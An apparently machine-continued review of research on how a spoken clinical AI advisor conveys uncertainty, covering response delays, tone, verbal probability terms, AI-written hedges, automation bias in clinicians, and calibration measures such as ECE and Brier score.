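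A silence before the answer may come from the network or the language model. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) tested delays of 1.5, 4 and 6.5 seconds in virtual reality and found that the experience got worse beyond four seconds. They cite earlier work in which people interpreted long waits as errors and waits of about five seconds as negative answers. If a slow connection can make a sure answer seem doubtful, the advisor shouldn't use an opening pause to express doubt.

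Maslych and colleagues also had their characters fill the wait with phrases such as "Hmm, let's see", which made the responses seem quicker. A product that uses "hmm" to cover delay can't also use it to warn that a dose may be wrong. *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) cites a study in which voice agents that used such phrases seemed less intelligent.

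An "um" might even increase trust for the wrong reason, by making the advisor seem human. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), an online experiment with 2,165 people, adding speech to a system's text made the system seem more human. A researcher quoted in LSE's *Should we trust the voice of AI* warns that people may rely too much on human-sounding systems, and gives surgery as one setting where trust needs to match what the system can do.

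Finally, an ordinary transcript doesn't record tone, so a doctor who goes back to it to check a dose would not see that the advisor had sounded unsure. Even an "uh" may be missing, because *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) notes that automatic transcripts are an unreliable source for counting such sounds. A hospital investigating a wrong dose would need the audio, or a log of the confidence value and the voice settings, to find out how the advisor had sounded.

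### Matching the tone to the words

These are good reasons not to rely on tone alone to convey an important doubt, but much weaker reasons to let the tone contradict the words. If the advisor says "I may have misheard the weight" in its usual brisk, assured voice, the doctor may believe the tone instead of the words. Slowing slightly on "misheard" and stressing "weight" would make the warning easier to notice. If noise hides the change in tone, the doctor can still hear the words, and they remain in the transcript.

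The rule applies to confident answers too. When the advisor has good reason to trust a dose, it should state it without a stray "uh" or a rising pitch at the end. Following the rule doesn't require the advisor to imitate a nervous human or the developer to choose a different tone for every level of confidence.

Tone matters most when the advisor asks a question. If it checks a patient's weight by saying "Eighteen, one-eight?", only the rising pitch marks this as a question. With a falling pitch, the same words sound like confirmation that the advisor heard the weight correctly, and the doctor may say nothing and wait for the dose.

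## What listeners understand from a spoken hedge

A doctor can hear every word of the question "Eighteen, one-eight?" and still mistake it for a confirmation. All four approaches assume that when the advisor means "there is a fair chance this is wrong", the doctor will understand roughly that. Researchers have tested this assumption for decades with words such as "likely", and more recently with hedges written by AI systems and occasionally with speech.

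### How likely is "likely"?

Researchers usually ask people what percentage a word stands for. *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* (Hashim, 2024) reviewed six such studies. Only one included doctors, a 1990 survey in which Shaw and Dear questioned 50 British doctors and medical students and 100 mothers.

| Word | Doctors and medical students | Mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 86–96% | 71–100% |
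| Likely | 64–90% | 49–83% |
| Possible | 27–65% | 45–79% |
| Unlikely | 6–26% | 9–45% |

The doctors' ranges were narrower than the mothers', except for "possible", but they were still wide enough to matter. A doctor at the bottom of the range for "likely" would expect about one answer in three to be wrong, while a doctor at the top would expect one in ten. Hashim found that people treat "likely" and "probable" as synonyms, so "probably" is unlikely to be understood more consistently.

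Hashim is fairly optimistic about words such as "likely", because people rank them in the same order and give each one similar numbers. The review proposes a standard scale on which "very likely" means about 90%, "likely" 70%, "possible" 40%, "unlikely" 20% and "very unlikely" 10%. But Hashim built the scale after dropping the words that people disagreed about most, and most of the studies are old and not very rigorous. Official bodies also use different scales. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022), "likely" means 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% to NATO.

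In *An Appropriate Verbal Probability Lexicon for Communicating Surgical Risks*, Harris, Tran and colleagues (2022) tried to build a similar scale for surgery but gave up. The 49 trainee ear, nose and throat surgeons they asked used 84 different expressions for risk, 56 of which came from only one surgeon each. Surgical risks are mostly small but differ greatly in size, and members of the public couldn't come up with enough distinct words to tell them apart.

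A good voice advisor would have the same problem. If it is right 98% of the time about one kind of dose and 92% of the time about another, it is four times as likely to be wrong about the second, but "very likely" describes both.

The meaning of a word like "high" also depends on what it describes. Harris and colleagues cite a survey in which anaesthetists and surgeons gave a percentage for a "high" risk of complications after an operation. The middle half of their answers ran from 10% to 40%. If an advisor warned of "a high chance I misheard the weight", a clinician might therefore understand a smaller risk than the advisor meant.

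Doctors have the same difficulty with advice from other doctors. *Communication in radiology* (2022) compared how radiologists and the doctors who read their reports at a cancer centre ranked phrases by certainty. The two groups' averages were close, at 7.8 and 7.6 for "suggestive of", but individual rankings varied widely, so the averages are little help to a doctor interpreting a single answer.

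### Saying the number

People understand a probability word much better when it comes with a number. In *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), 924 people read statements from American intelligence reports and gave the range of probabilities they thought each one meant. With words alone, their ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. When the official range followed the word in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", the overlap rose to 66%.

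Putting the numbers in a linked table, or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, made much less difference. In an earlier study that Wintle and colleagues describe, people opened such a table only one time in eight. A hospital that handed out a card explaining what its advisor meant by "probably" could expect a similar result. Practice might work better than a card. People in Zhou and colleagues' experiment learned how reliable an AI system's wording was after about 20 rounds, but they had only confident and doubtful wording to tell apart.

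Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested words, numbers and both together on 1,202 people. Numbers did better than words, and the preprint of their paper reports that adding the word to the number brought no further gain. A voice advisor could therefore say "seventy percent" instead of "probably", which would take 0.4 seconds longer, and would not need to say both.

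These were all written statements, and a number may be harder to use when it arrives by ear.

### Hedges from AI systems

An AI system that words its own hedges may also use a word differently from its listener. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared language models' readings of probability words with combined results from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the words in much the same order but gave them higher probabilities than people did. If a model uses "likely" to mean 80% and a doctor takes it to mean 70%, the doctor will be slightly too cautious when the model says its dose is "likely" right. But if the model says "It's unlikely I misheard" when it estimates a 25% risk, the doctor may assume 20% and be slightly too confident.

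Some models even use hedges in ways that conflict with their ordinary meaning. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the average probability that went with each phrase when GPT-4o answered a set of science questions. "Pretty sure" came out at 100%, "I think" at 71% and "almost certain" at 68%. A listener who took these phrases in their ordinary sense would wrongly assume that "almost certain" meant a higher probability than "I think".

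People's judgements also separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones less well than the model's own confidence scores do. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely models' answers were to be right. They compared these judgements with the models' own confidence, calculated from the probabilities each model gave to its possible answers, which users don't normally see. When one right and one wrong answer were paired, the models' confidence was higher for the right answer in 75–78% of pairs. Among people who read the models' ordinary explanations, confidence was higher for the right answer in only 59–60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

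In a second experiment, the models opened their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each phrase moved people's confidence in the right direction. Longer explanations also raised people's confidence, but made them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suits spoken answers, which have to be short. A hedge and answer without an explanation had a median length of nine words, or 3.6 seconds of speech, while one model's long explanations ran to 115 words, or 46 seconds.

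Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, to see what would have happened if it always had. Participants' judgements moved closer to the models', but they chose no more correct answers, because most of them knew too little about the subjects to do better. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, against 39% for the model on the same questions. A doctor who has forgotten a dose has similarly little basis for overruling a voice advisor.

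Hedges in natural sentences are much more varied than "sure" and "not sure". Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had four models write answers at five levels of confidence and paid online workers to score 10,000 of them from 0 to 100. Each answer got five scores. The researchers kept only the 1,622 answers for which at least three scores were close to the average for the intended level.

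Careless scoring explains some of that loss, since a few workers rated an outright refusal to answer as fully confident. But Tao and colleagues accept that people really do interpret hedges differently, and say that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% to one person and 70% to another. Their filter makes hedges look clearer than they are. A developer who tests an advisor's wording against the remaining answers would cover only hedges that people largely agree about.

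The language matters too. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), bilingual people saw hard geography questions, each with the opening words of an AI system's reply, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. Half were in English and half in French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each pair of languages.

| Language | Relied on emphatic wording | GPT-4o's emphatic answers that were wrong | Estimated overreliance |
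|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7.5% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 8.7% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 11.7% |

The last column multiplies the first two figures to estimate how often someone would rely on a wrong answer that sounded certain. The estimates are rough because the error rates come from a separate set of exam questions. People relied on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones, which supports the earlier finding that listeners take an unhedged answer as confident.

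GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do, but the same people who heeded a hedge in English were more likely to ignore its Japanese equivalent. Rathi and colleagues suggest that a hedge means less where hedging is normal. If so, an advisor that says "I think" before every dose could lead its users to ignore the phrase in any language. A hospital with staff from several countries would also need to test each translation, because a hedge that works in English may not work in another language.

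### Forecasts read aloud

Almost everyone in those studies read the hedges. Two papers by Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024), *From Delays to Densities* and *Voicing Uncertainty*, compared reading with listening. Both used a road-salting task, and *From Delays to Densities* reported two experiments with it. Participants had a pretend budget of $12,000 for 12 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a night when they froze cost $3,000, so it made sense to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in three. Each person got the forecasts as a synthetic voice, a paragraph of text or a graph. In *Voicing Uncertainty*, people who got speech or text also saw the outline of a graph with its temperature scale removed.

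| Participants | Decisions after speech | Trust in speech |
|---|---|---|
| 109 | Riskier than with a graph | Higher than for text or a graph |
| 396 | No clear difference | Higher than for a graph |
| 218 (*Voicing Uncertainty*) | More often wrong in both directions | No clear difference |

In the experiment with 109 people, those who saw a graph started salting roads at almost exactly the right forecast temperature. Those who listened waited until the forecast was about half a degree Fahrenheit colder than that. This small error did not recur among the 396 people in the next experiment, who were more cautious in general.

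*Voicing Uncertainty*, by Stokes and colleagues, found the same effect with six different voices. Listeners took more unwise risks than the other groups, but they also salted more often when they didn't need to, so hearing the forecast seems to have made it harder to use rather than just making people bolder. Yet listeners were more confident in their decisions than people who read the same words, rating their chance of being right at 85.5% on average, against 82.4%. A clinician who hears an advisor's answer might likewise understand it less well than one who reads it, but feel more confident in it.

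In experiments by Stokes and colleagues, hedging did not clearly change listeners' decisions. Some listeners heard a plain forecast, while others heard one full of phrases such as "might be around" and "could potentially", with the numbers and hedges spoken in a slower, lower voice. In the larger experiment, the vaguest version also ended on a questioning tone. The vaguer forecasts did make people somewhat more cautious when the researchers pooled the results for speech, text and graphs.

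Every spoken forecast in the experiments already included a percentage and temperature ranges, so "might" told people almost nothing new. The results therefore don't show that a doctor would ignore "probably" in "Probably one thousand and eighty milligrams", where the hedge is the only sign of doubt. They do suggest that adding hedges to an answer that already states its uncertainty in numbers wastes time.

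### What a listener remembers

The spoken forecasts in *Voicing Uncertainty* lasted about 30 seconds. People could replay them freely but played them only once in 69% of cases, and only 12 people said they wrote the numbers down. Stokes and colleagues think the effort of remembering it all may explain some of the poor decisions. They cite research in which people remembered short paragraphs better when they heard them and long ones better when they read them, though other studies they cite favour text. A dose stated in nine words is short enough for listening to work well.

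No experiment seems to have tested whether people remember a spoken hedge better at the start of an answer or at the end. The nearest evidence is that people remember the first and last words of a list best. The advantage for the last words disappears if people have to do something else for half a minute before recalling the list. This suggests that a doctor who turns to the nurse straight after the answer is more likely to forget a closing caveat than an opening one. But a doctor may remember a caveat better than a word in a list because it is alarming.

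A hedge at the start may be less effective when a long explanation follows it. Steyvers and colleagues always put the hedge first, and people's confidence rose when the explanation after it was longer. Because the researchers never varied the hedge's position, the extra length may have reassured people wherever the hedge stood. The safer design is to put the hedge first and say very little after the dose.

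There also seem to be no studies of how well people understand hedges over noise or while doing a second task. The salting experiments used paid members of the public at their own computers. Doctors agree more closely than the public about what most probability words mean, so these experiments may exaggerate the problem in that respect. They may also understate it, because the participants had no alarms, interruptions or patient's life to worry about.

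The doctor may also have to pass the answer on, usually to the nurse who is drawing up the drug. Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) studied how people retell uncertain messages from official documents, and found that people repeat numbers accurately more often than words. Their study was a conference poster about politics, health and the economy, so it is weak evidence about a resuscitation room. Still, "Probably one thousand and eighty" could plausibly become "One thousand and eighty" by the time it reaches the nurse, who would then have no reason to query it.

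### "That's probably right"

Suppose the advisor gives the dose for the 18 kg child and the doctor reads it back: "One thousand and eighty?" The advisor is unsure of the child's weight and estimates a 69% chance that the dose is right. It replies, "That's probably right."

Suppose the advisor tells two doctors that a dose is "probably" right, and a pharmacist is five minutes away. One doctor takes "probably" to mean 64% and the other takes it to mean 90%, the bottom and top of the range in Shaw and Dear's survey. Given the earlier figures for the harm of waiting, it is better to give the dose than to wait if it has more than an 85% chance of being right. The first doctor therefore waits for the pharmacist, and the second starts the infusion. Both reasoned correctly from what they understood, but the second acted on a dose that the advisor considered much less reliable than 90%.

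The doctors' different interpretations of "probably" affect the treatment only if the pharmacist would take between two and a half and about fifteen and a half minutes to answer. Both doctors would wait for a faster answer, and both would go ahead if it would take longer.

A doctor who hears "that's probably right" may not hear any doubt. In *How Uncertainty Is Talked About in Language Discordant and Concordant Health Consultations* (2026), 28 doctors, nurses and physiotherapists used "probably" with patients more than any other adverb of doubt, and three times as often as "maybe". A colleague who answers a read-back with "that's probably right" often means "yes, go ahead". A doctor who hears "probably" all day has little reason to treat it as a warning, especially when it comes with "right".

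If the advisor had said "seventy percent," both doctors would have seen that the figure was below 85% and waited for the pharmacist. But neither wording mentions the weight, so they would have waited five minutes over a doubt that either doctor could have settled at once. The advisor has to confirm or correct a read-back, and it could do neither until it had asked about the weight.

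## Whether signalled doubt helps clinicians reject wrong advice

A clinician who understands a hedge can still respond to it badly. After hearing "probably" several times, they may start to doubt everything the advisor says, and then delay or discard right answers along with wrong ones. A hedge therefore helps if it makes clinicians reject wrong advice more than right advice, not if it merely lowers their trust in all advice.

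*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of clinicians who used AI advice. It calls on researchers to help clinicians accept advice only when it deserves trust, instead of trying to raise trust in general. Only two of the 45 studies tested the effect of showing how certain the system was. In one of those two, clinicians' diagnoses improved overall but got worse when the system expressed high certainty.

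### Two rates to compare

Measuring whether signalled doubt helps requires both the share of right advice that people follow and the share of wrong advice that they follow, which is the rate of overreliance. Subtracting the second from the first gives a gap of 100 points for someone who follows all the right advice and none of the wrong, and zero for someone who follows all the advice or none of it.

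Poelitz and colleagues used this measure in their puzzle study, in which people decided whether to accept an AI system's moves.

| The system's message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| Also describes the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| Description, plus hedges on moves known to be wrong | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
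| Description, plus hedges based on the system's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |

The gap was nearly four times as wide when the hedges fell on real errors, even though people rated the system's apparent confidence about the same in both hedged versions (58.5 and 56.6 out of 100). Measuring only apparent confidence would have missed this difference. The researchers could place the hedges on errors because they knew which moves were wrong, which a real advisor doesn't.

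Both rates should cover every answer, including those without a hedge, because hedging some answers can change how people treat the rest. They also need weighting, because right answers are usually much more common than wrong ones. Let *e* be the share of advice that is wrong. Suppose hedging lowers the rate at which people follow wrong advice by *a* points, and the rate at which they follow right advice by *b* points. It prevents more mistakes than it causes when

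*e* × *a* > (1 − *e*) × *b*

For an advisor that is wrong 5% of the time, *a* has to be more than 19 times *b*. In the puzzle study, even perfectly placed hedges achieved a ratio of only about four, lowering acceptance of wrong moves by 20.7 points and of right moves by 4.9.

The two mistakes rarely do equal harm, though. If giving a wrong dose is 100 times as harmful as pausing over a right one, *a* needs to be only about a fifth of *b*. Even distrusting every answer would then be worthwhile, but in that case the doctor should simply check every dose, and a hedge would add nothing. Hedges are useful when there isn't time to check everything, and then it is important that they are attached mostly to wrong answers.

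### Pharmacists checking pills

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few experiments that let readers calculate both rates for clinicians. Thirty American pharmacists judged whether the pills in photographs of filled medicine vials matched a reference picture. Each checked 100 vials alone and 100 with AI help.

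For half of the pharmacists, the system showed only whether the pills' imprint, colour, shape and dividing line matched. The other half also saw its uncertainty, as a histogram of 50 probability estimates for each image. The model is right more than 98% of the time, but the researchers selected images that were difficult for it to classify so that pharmacists would see enough errors. The system's advice was right for 82 of the 100 vials.

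The table gives the share of correct decisions. The figures for pharmacists working alone come from a different set of images, so they are the same whatever the AI advised.

| AI advice | Vials | Alone | AI without uncertainty | AI with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly approves a correct fill | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Rightly rejects a wrong fill | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
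| Wrongly approves a wrong fill | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Wrongly rejects a correct fill | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The third row matters most for safety, because a pharmacist who follows the AI in those cases gives the patient the wrong drug. Showing uncertainty seems to have helped, but each pharmacist saw only two such vials. Pharmacists made 25 correct decisions out of 30 with the histogram and 23 out of 30 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Much more data supports the drawback in the first row, where pharmacists who saw the histogram rejected about 46 more correct fills out of 900.

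Across all four rows, showing uncertainty lowered the rate at which pharmacists followed wrong advice from 19.3% to 14.1%, and the rate at which they followed right advice from 97.2% to 94.6%. The gap between the two rates widened by less than three points. Because most of the advice was right, pharmacists who saw the uncertainty made slightly fewer correct decisions overall (93.1%, against 94.2% for those who didn't). Both groups did better than pharmacists working alone, who were correct 91.3% of the time.

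For every 100 vials, pharmacists with the histogram would let through about 1.2 wrong drugs instead of 2.3, but would reject 5.8 correct fills instead of 3.5. Lester and colleagues think this is a good trade, which seems right for a pharmacy, where a rejected vial gets a second look. The trade is harder to judge in an emergency, where rejecting a correct dose delays treatment.

Lester and colleagues suggest that the histogram reminded pharmacists that the AI could be wrong, so they rejected more vials whatever it advised. That explanation fits the first three rows but not the last, in which pharmacists who saw the AI's uncertainty were more willing to accept a vial it had wrongly told them to reject. Some of them may have used the histogram to judge individual pieces of advice, rather than just becoming more cautious.

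The pharmacists who saw the uncertainty also decided between 0.3 and 1.9 seconds faster than those who saw plain advice, depending on the combination. This is surprising, since they had more to look at. The histogram may explain little of the difference, because the two groups were different people and the faster group was about seven years younger on average.

The pharmacists followed slightly less of the system's advice when it showed uncertainty, yet a companion paper found that they trusted it more. This is another reason to measure what people do instead of asking how they feel about a system.

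### Spoken consultations with written advice

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose replies came from a language model. In 140 of the 260 consultations, a separate AI system followed the conversation and suggested diagnoses, questions and examinations in real time. In the other 120, the system ran in the background without showing the doctor anything.

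The trial is useful here because it measured how doctors respond to right and wrong suggestions during a consultation. However, it didn't compare advice with and without signs of doubt, and the system listened to speech but showed its advice on a screen.

Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the correct diagnosis was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. The doctor's first choice was correct in 57% of consultations with the AI and 48% without it, a smaller difference that could be due to chance. The doctors without the AI weren't allowed to look anything up, so the AI's benefit over ordinary practice may be smaller. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the system.

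When the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it agreed with it 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it still gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time, presumably because some cases mislead doctors and models alike. Overreliance can therefore account for only the 17-point difference. The plausible range runs from 3 points lower to 37 points higher agreement among doctors who saw the suggestion, so the difference isn't statistically significant, and the trial was too small to show whether overreliance is a serious problem.

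The trial's raw counts allow the same comparison for right suggestions.

| | Suggestion visible | Suggestion hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a right suggestion | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) | 18 points |
| Agreed with a wrong suggestion | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) | 16 points |

Seeing the AI's suggestion made doctors more likely to agree with it by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. Their agreement was 25 percentage points higher for right suggestions than for wrong ones when the suggestion was visible, and 24 points higher when it was hidden. Doctors seem to have done better with the AI because it was right more often than wrong, not because they could tell which suggestions to follow. Signalling doubt about the suggestions most likely to be wrong could therefore help a lot.

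The AI helped most with the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, but accuracy fell by 8 points in the easiest quarter. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because Cusacovich and colleagues graded difficulty by how well the doctors without AI had done. A case those doctors happened to get wrong would count as hard, and the AI would then appear to help with it. Still, advice can do little good when the doctor would have got the case right anyway, and it can do harm.

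### How experts respond to wrong suggestions

Wrong suggestions also mislead radiologists, who are used to making difficult judgements from images. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms for suspicion of cancer with help from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

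| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades with a right suggestion | Correct grades with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Some of the fall in accuracy may have another cause. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how the radiologists would have graded the same images alone. The early run of correct suggestions may also have encouraged them to trust the system. A good advisor would encourage the same trust in ordinary use, since it might give dozens of right answers before the first wrong one.

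AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer study in which ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial system. Among cancers the system failed to mark, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same study, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

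The readers were much better at resisting false alarms. When the system marked something in a mammogram that showed no cancer, they correctly cleared 39% of cases, compared with 21% when they read the same cases without it. They seem to have treated a mark as something to investigate and the absence of a mark as reassurance. Eye-tracking partly supports this. Readers' eyes paused slightly less often, and for slightly less time, on cases where the system had missed a cancer, but these changes were far smaller than the fall in detection.

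An unhedged answer from a voice advisor may reassure a doctor the way an unmarked mammogram does, so an advisor that rarely warns has to be especially good at detecting its own errors.

Experience seems to protect people better against some errors than others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which an AI system had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these wrongly marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Even a senior doctor who has forgotten a dose is closer to the inexperienced readers.

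Teaching clinicians about AI may not be enough to help them reject wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI and clinical reasoning, includes a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Training may still help, but a developer can't assume that clinicians who know the advisor makes mistakes will spot a particular one.

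### Hedges, confident wording and commands

Most of the studies above compare advice with no advice, or right advice with wrong advice. Three others varied only how the advice was worded. Two of those three predate 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest, because people have become much more used to AI systems.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 members of the public eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time. For some participants, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", while others saw an impersonal version such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

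People who saw the first-person hedges agreed with the system less often and gave more correct answers than people who saw no hedges. An exploratory analysis suggested that they improved because they relied less on the system's wrong answers, though they still followed some of them. The impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which could have been due to chance. The weaker effects fit the research in which people found impersonal statements more trustworthy, because a hedge that sounds more trustworthy may be less likely to make someone check the answer.

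Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges still improved accuracy. Participants could open the sources or search elsewhere, and even an uninformative hedge can help if it prompts a check that shows whether the answer is right. In the puzzle study, people couldn't see the board to check a move, and badly placed hedges mainly made them reject good moves. The search engine in Kim's study was also wrong half the time, so a check was far more likely to find an error than it would be with a good medical advisor.

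Confident wording can make people less likely to reject wrong advice without their noticing. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 online workers one AI-written explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short scenario. Each explanation used hedged, neutral or confident language, and most contained errors that the researchers had inserted. Confident phrases such as "without doubt" lowered the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. Readers' agreement with the judgement and their trust in the system hardly changed.

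A hospital that surveyed its staff about a confident-sounding advisor might therefore find nothing wrong, even if staff had become worse at spotting its errors. But moral judgements differ greatly from drug doses, and the readers had no time limit. Park and colleagues also found that people noticed missing steps 39% of the time, compared with 69% for contradictions and 66% for invented details. Giving a dose without the weight used to calculate it is a missing step of this kind.

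An advisor can also choose whether to tell the clinician what to do. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to send the police only if they thought the patient might turn violent. Some had no AI advice. Others saw either a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", or a neutral description, such as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence".

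Half of the advice came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased to recommend calling the police much more often for African-American or Muslim men. The table shows how a recommendation or flag changed the odds that a clinician would call the police. A value of 1 means no effect.

| | Unbiased model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 2.74 | 2.82 |
| Description | 1.57 | 0.87 |

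Clinicians followed both models' commands about equally. When the commands were biased, clinicians' odds of calling the police were about 50% higher for African-American men than for white men, and for Muslim men than for men whose religion the summary didn't mention. Neither clinicians without AI advice nor those who saw the biased model's descriptions showed this bias.

The descriptions had a drawback, since clinicians also gave less weight to the unbiased model when it only described the risk. But the drop was larger for the biased model. A good hedge should produce the same pattern, though the descriptions Adam and colleagues used didn't express any doubt. The two columns don't correspond exactly to right and wrong advice, because even a biased model can be right about a particular call.

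If the advisor mishears eighteen kilos as eighty, it could give the wrong dose as a command, "Give three thousand milligrams", or as a description, "The guideline dose for eighty kilos is three thousand milligrams". The description takes 2.4 seconds longer but lets the doctor check the weight. Adding "for eighteen kilos" to a correct dose allows the same check.

### Deciding against the clock

The clinicians in these experiments read the advice, and most had time to think about it. Lester and colleagues timed the pharmacists but did not hurry them. The Madrid doctors worked at home in a quiet room, with a headset. They took about 35 seconds longer per consultation when they had the AI, and an emergency doctor may not have that extra time.

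The earlier spoken test by González and colleagues gives some reason to think that hearing a confidence figure can improve reliance, although the participants were online workers whose decisions did not affect anyone's treatment. Those who heard only the answer accepted correct answers about 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The difference was about 36 points for those who also heard a calibrated confidence percentage. Both differences are calculated from the reported overall accuracy, which is possible because the system was right half the time.

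*How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2020) shows how much time pressure can reduce the value of a source that people have to check for themselves. In the experiment, 109 final-year medical students, doctors and nurses answered 16 clinical questions from memory, then again after using a search engine for medical papers, with a limit of three, six or nine minutes per question. The search engine didn't use AI to generate answers.

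| Time pressure that participants felt | Correct from memory | Correct after searching |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 36.1% | 64.7% |
| Medium | 35.4% | 54.9% |
| High | 30.7% | 41.0% |

People who felt rushed gained about a third as much from searching as those who didn't feel rushed, and were more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. The researchers grouped the answers by how rushed people said they felt rather than by their time limit, so the hardest questions may have ended up in the high-pressure group. Even the shortest limit was three minutes, which is a long time during a seizure.

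These results support using a spoken advisor, since a direct answer spares the doctor from reading papers. They also suggest caution about hedges that send the doctor to read something. "I'm not sure, check the guideline" may help a doctor who has nine minutes, but a doctor with one minute may find nothing useful, or may misread a page and abandon a correct dose.

The FDA expects urgency to make clinicians follow wrong advice more often, but it could also make them ignore right advice. Emergency dispatchers in the 2021 Copenhagen trial, for example, did no better with machine alerts than without them. Jackson and colleagues also cite two deployments in which clinicians rejected AI advice that conflicted with their first judgement, and patients did no better as a result. If people under pressure stick to their own plan, adding doubt to right advice would make them ignore it more often.

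Those dispatchers and clinicians had already formed their own judgement when the advice arrived. The doctor treating the seizure asked because they hadn't formed one, so the more likely danger is that they will trust a wrong dose too readily.

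## Whether the advisor can tell when it is likely to be wrong

A hedge protects the clinician only if the advisor can estimate which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Every kind of hedge except a generic disclaimer depends on that estimate, including confidence labels, rare warnings, handovers and a hesitant voice.

### Two measures of confidence

Researchers mostly judge such estimates with two measures. Both need test questions with known answers and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each answer the system gives.

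Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n* is the number of answers and *n*ₘ the number in bin *m*. A perfectly calibrated system scores zero.

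The Brier score treats each answer separately. If *p* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Brier score = (1 / *n*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)²

Lower is better here too. A wrong answer at 100% confidence adds 1 to the sum, and any answer at 50% adds 0.25.

Suppose two advisors answer the same ten dosing questions and each gets eight right. Advisor A reports 80% confidence in every answer. Advisor B reports 95% confidence in each of its eight right answers and 20% in each of its two wrong ones.

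| | Advisor A | Advisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 80% | 80% |
| Answers right | 80% | 80% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.08 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Right answer has the higher confidence | 50% of pairs | 100% of pairs |

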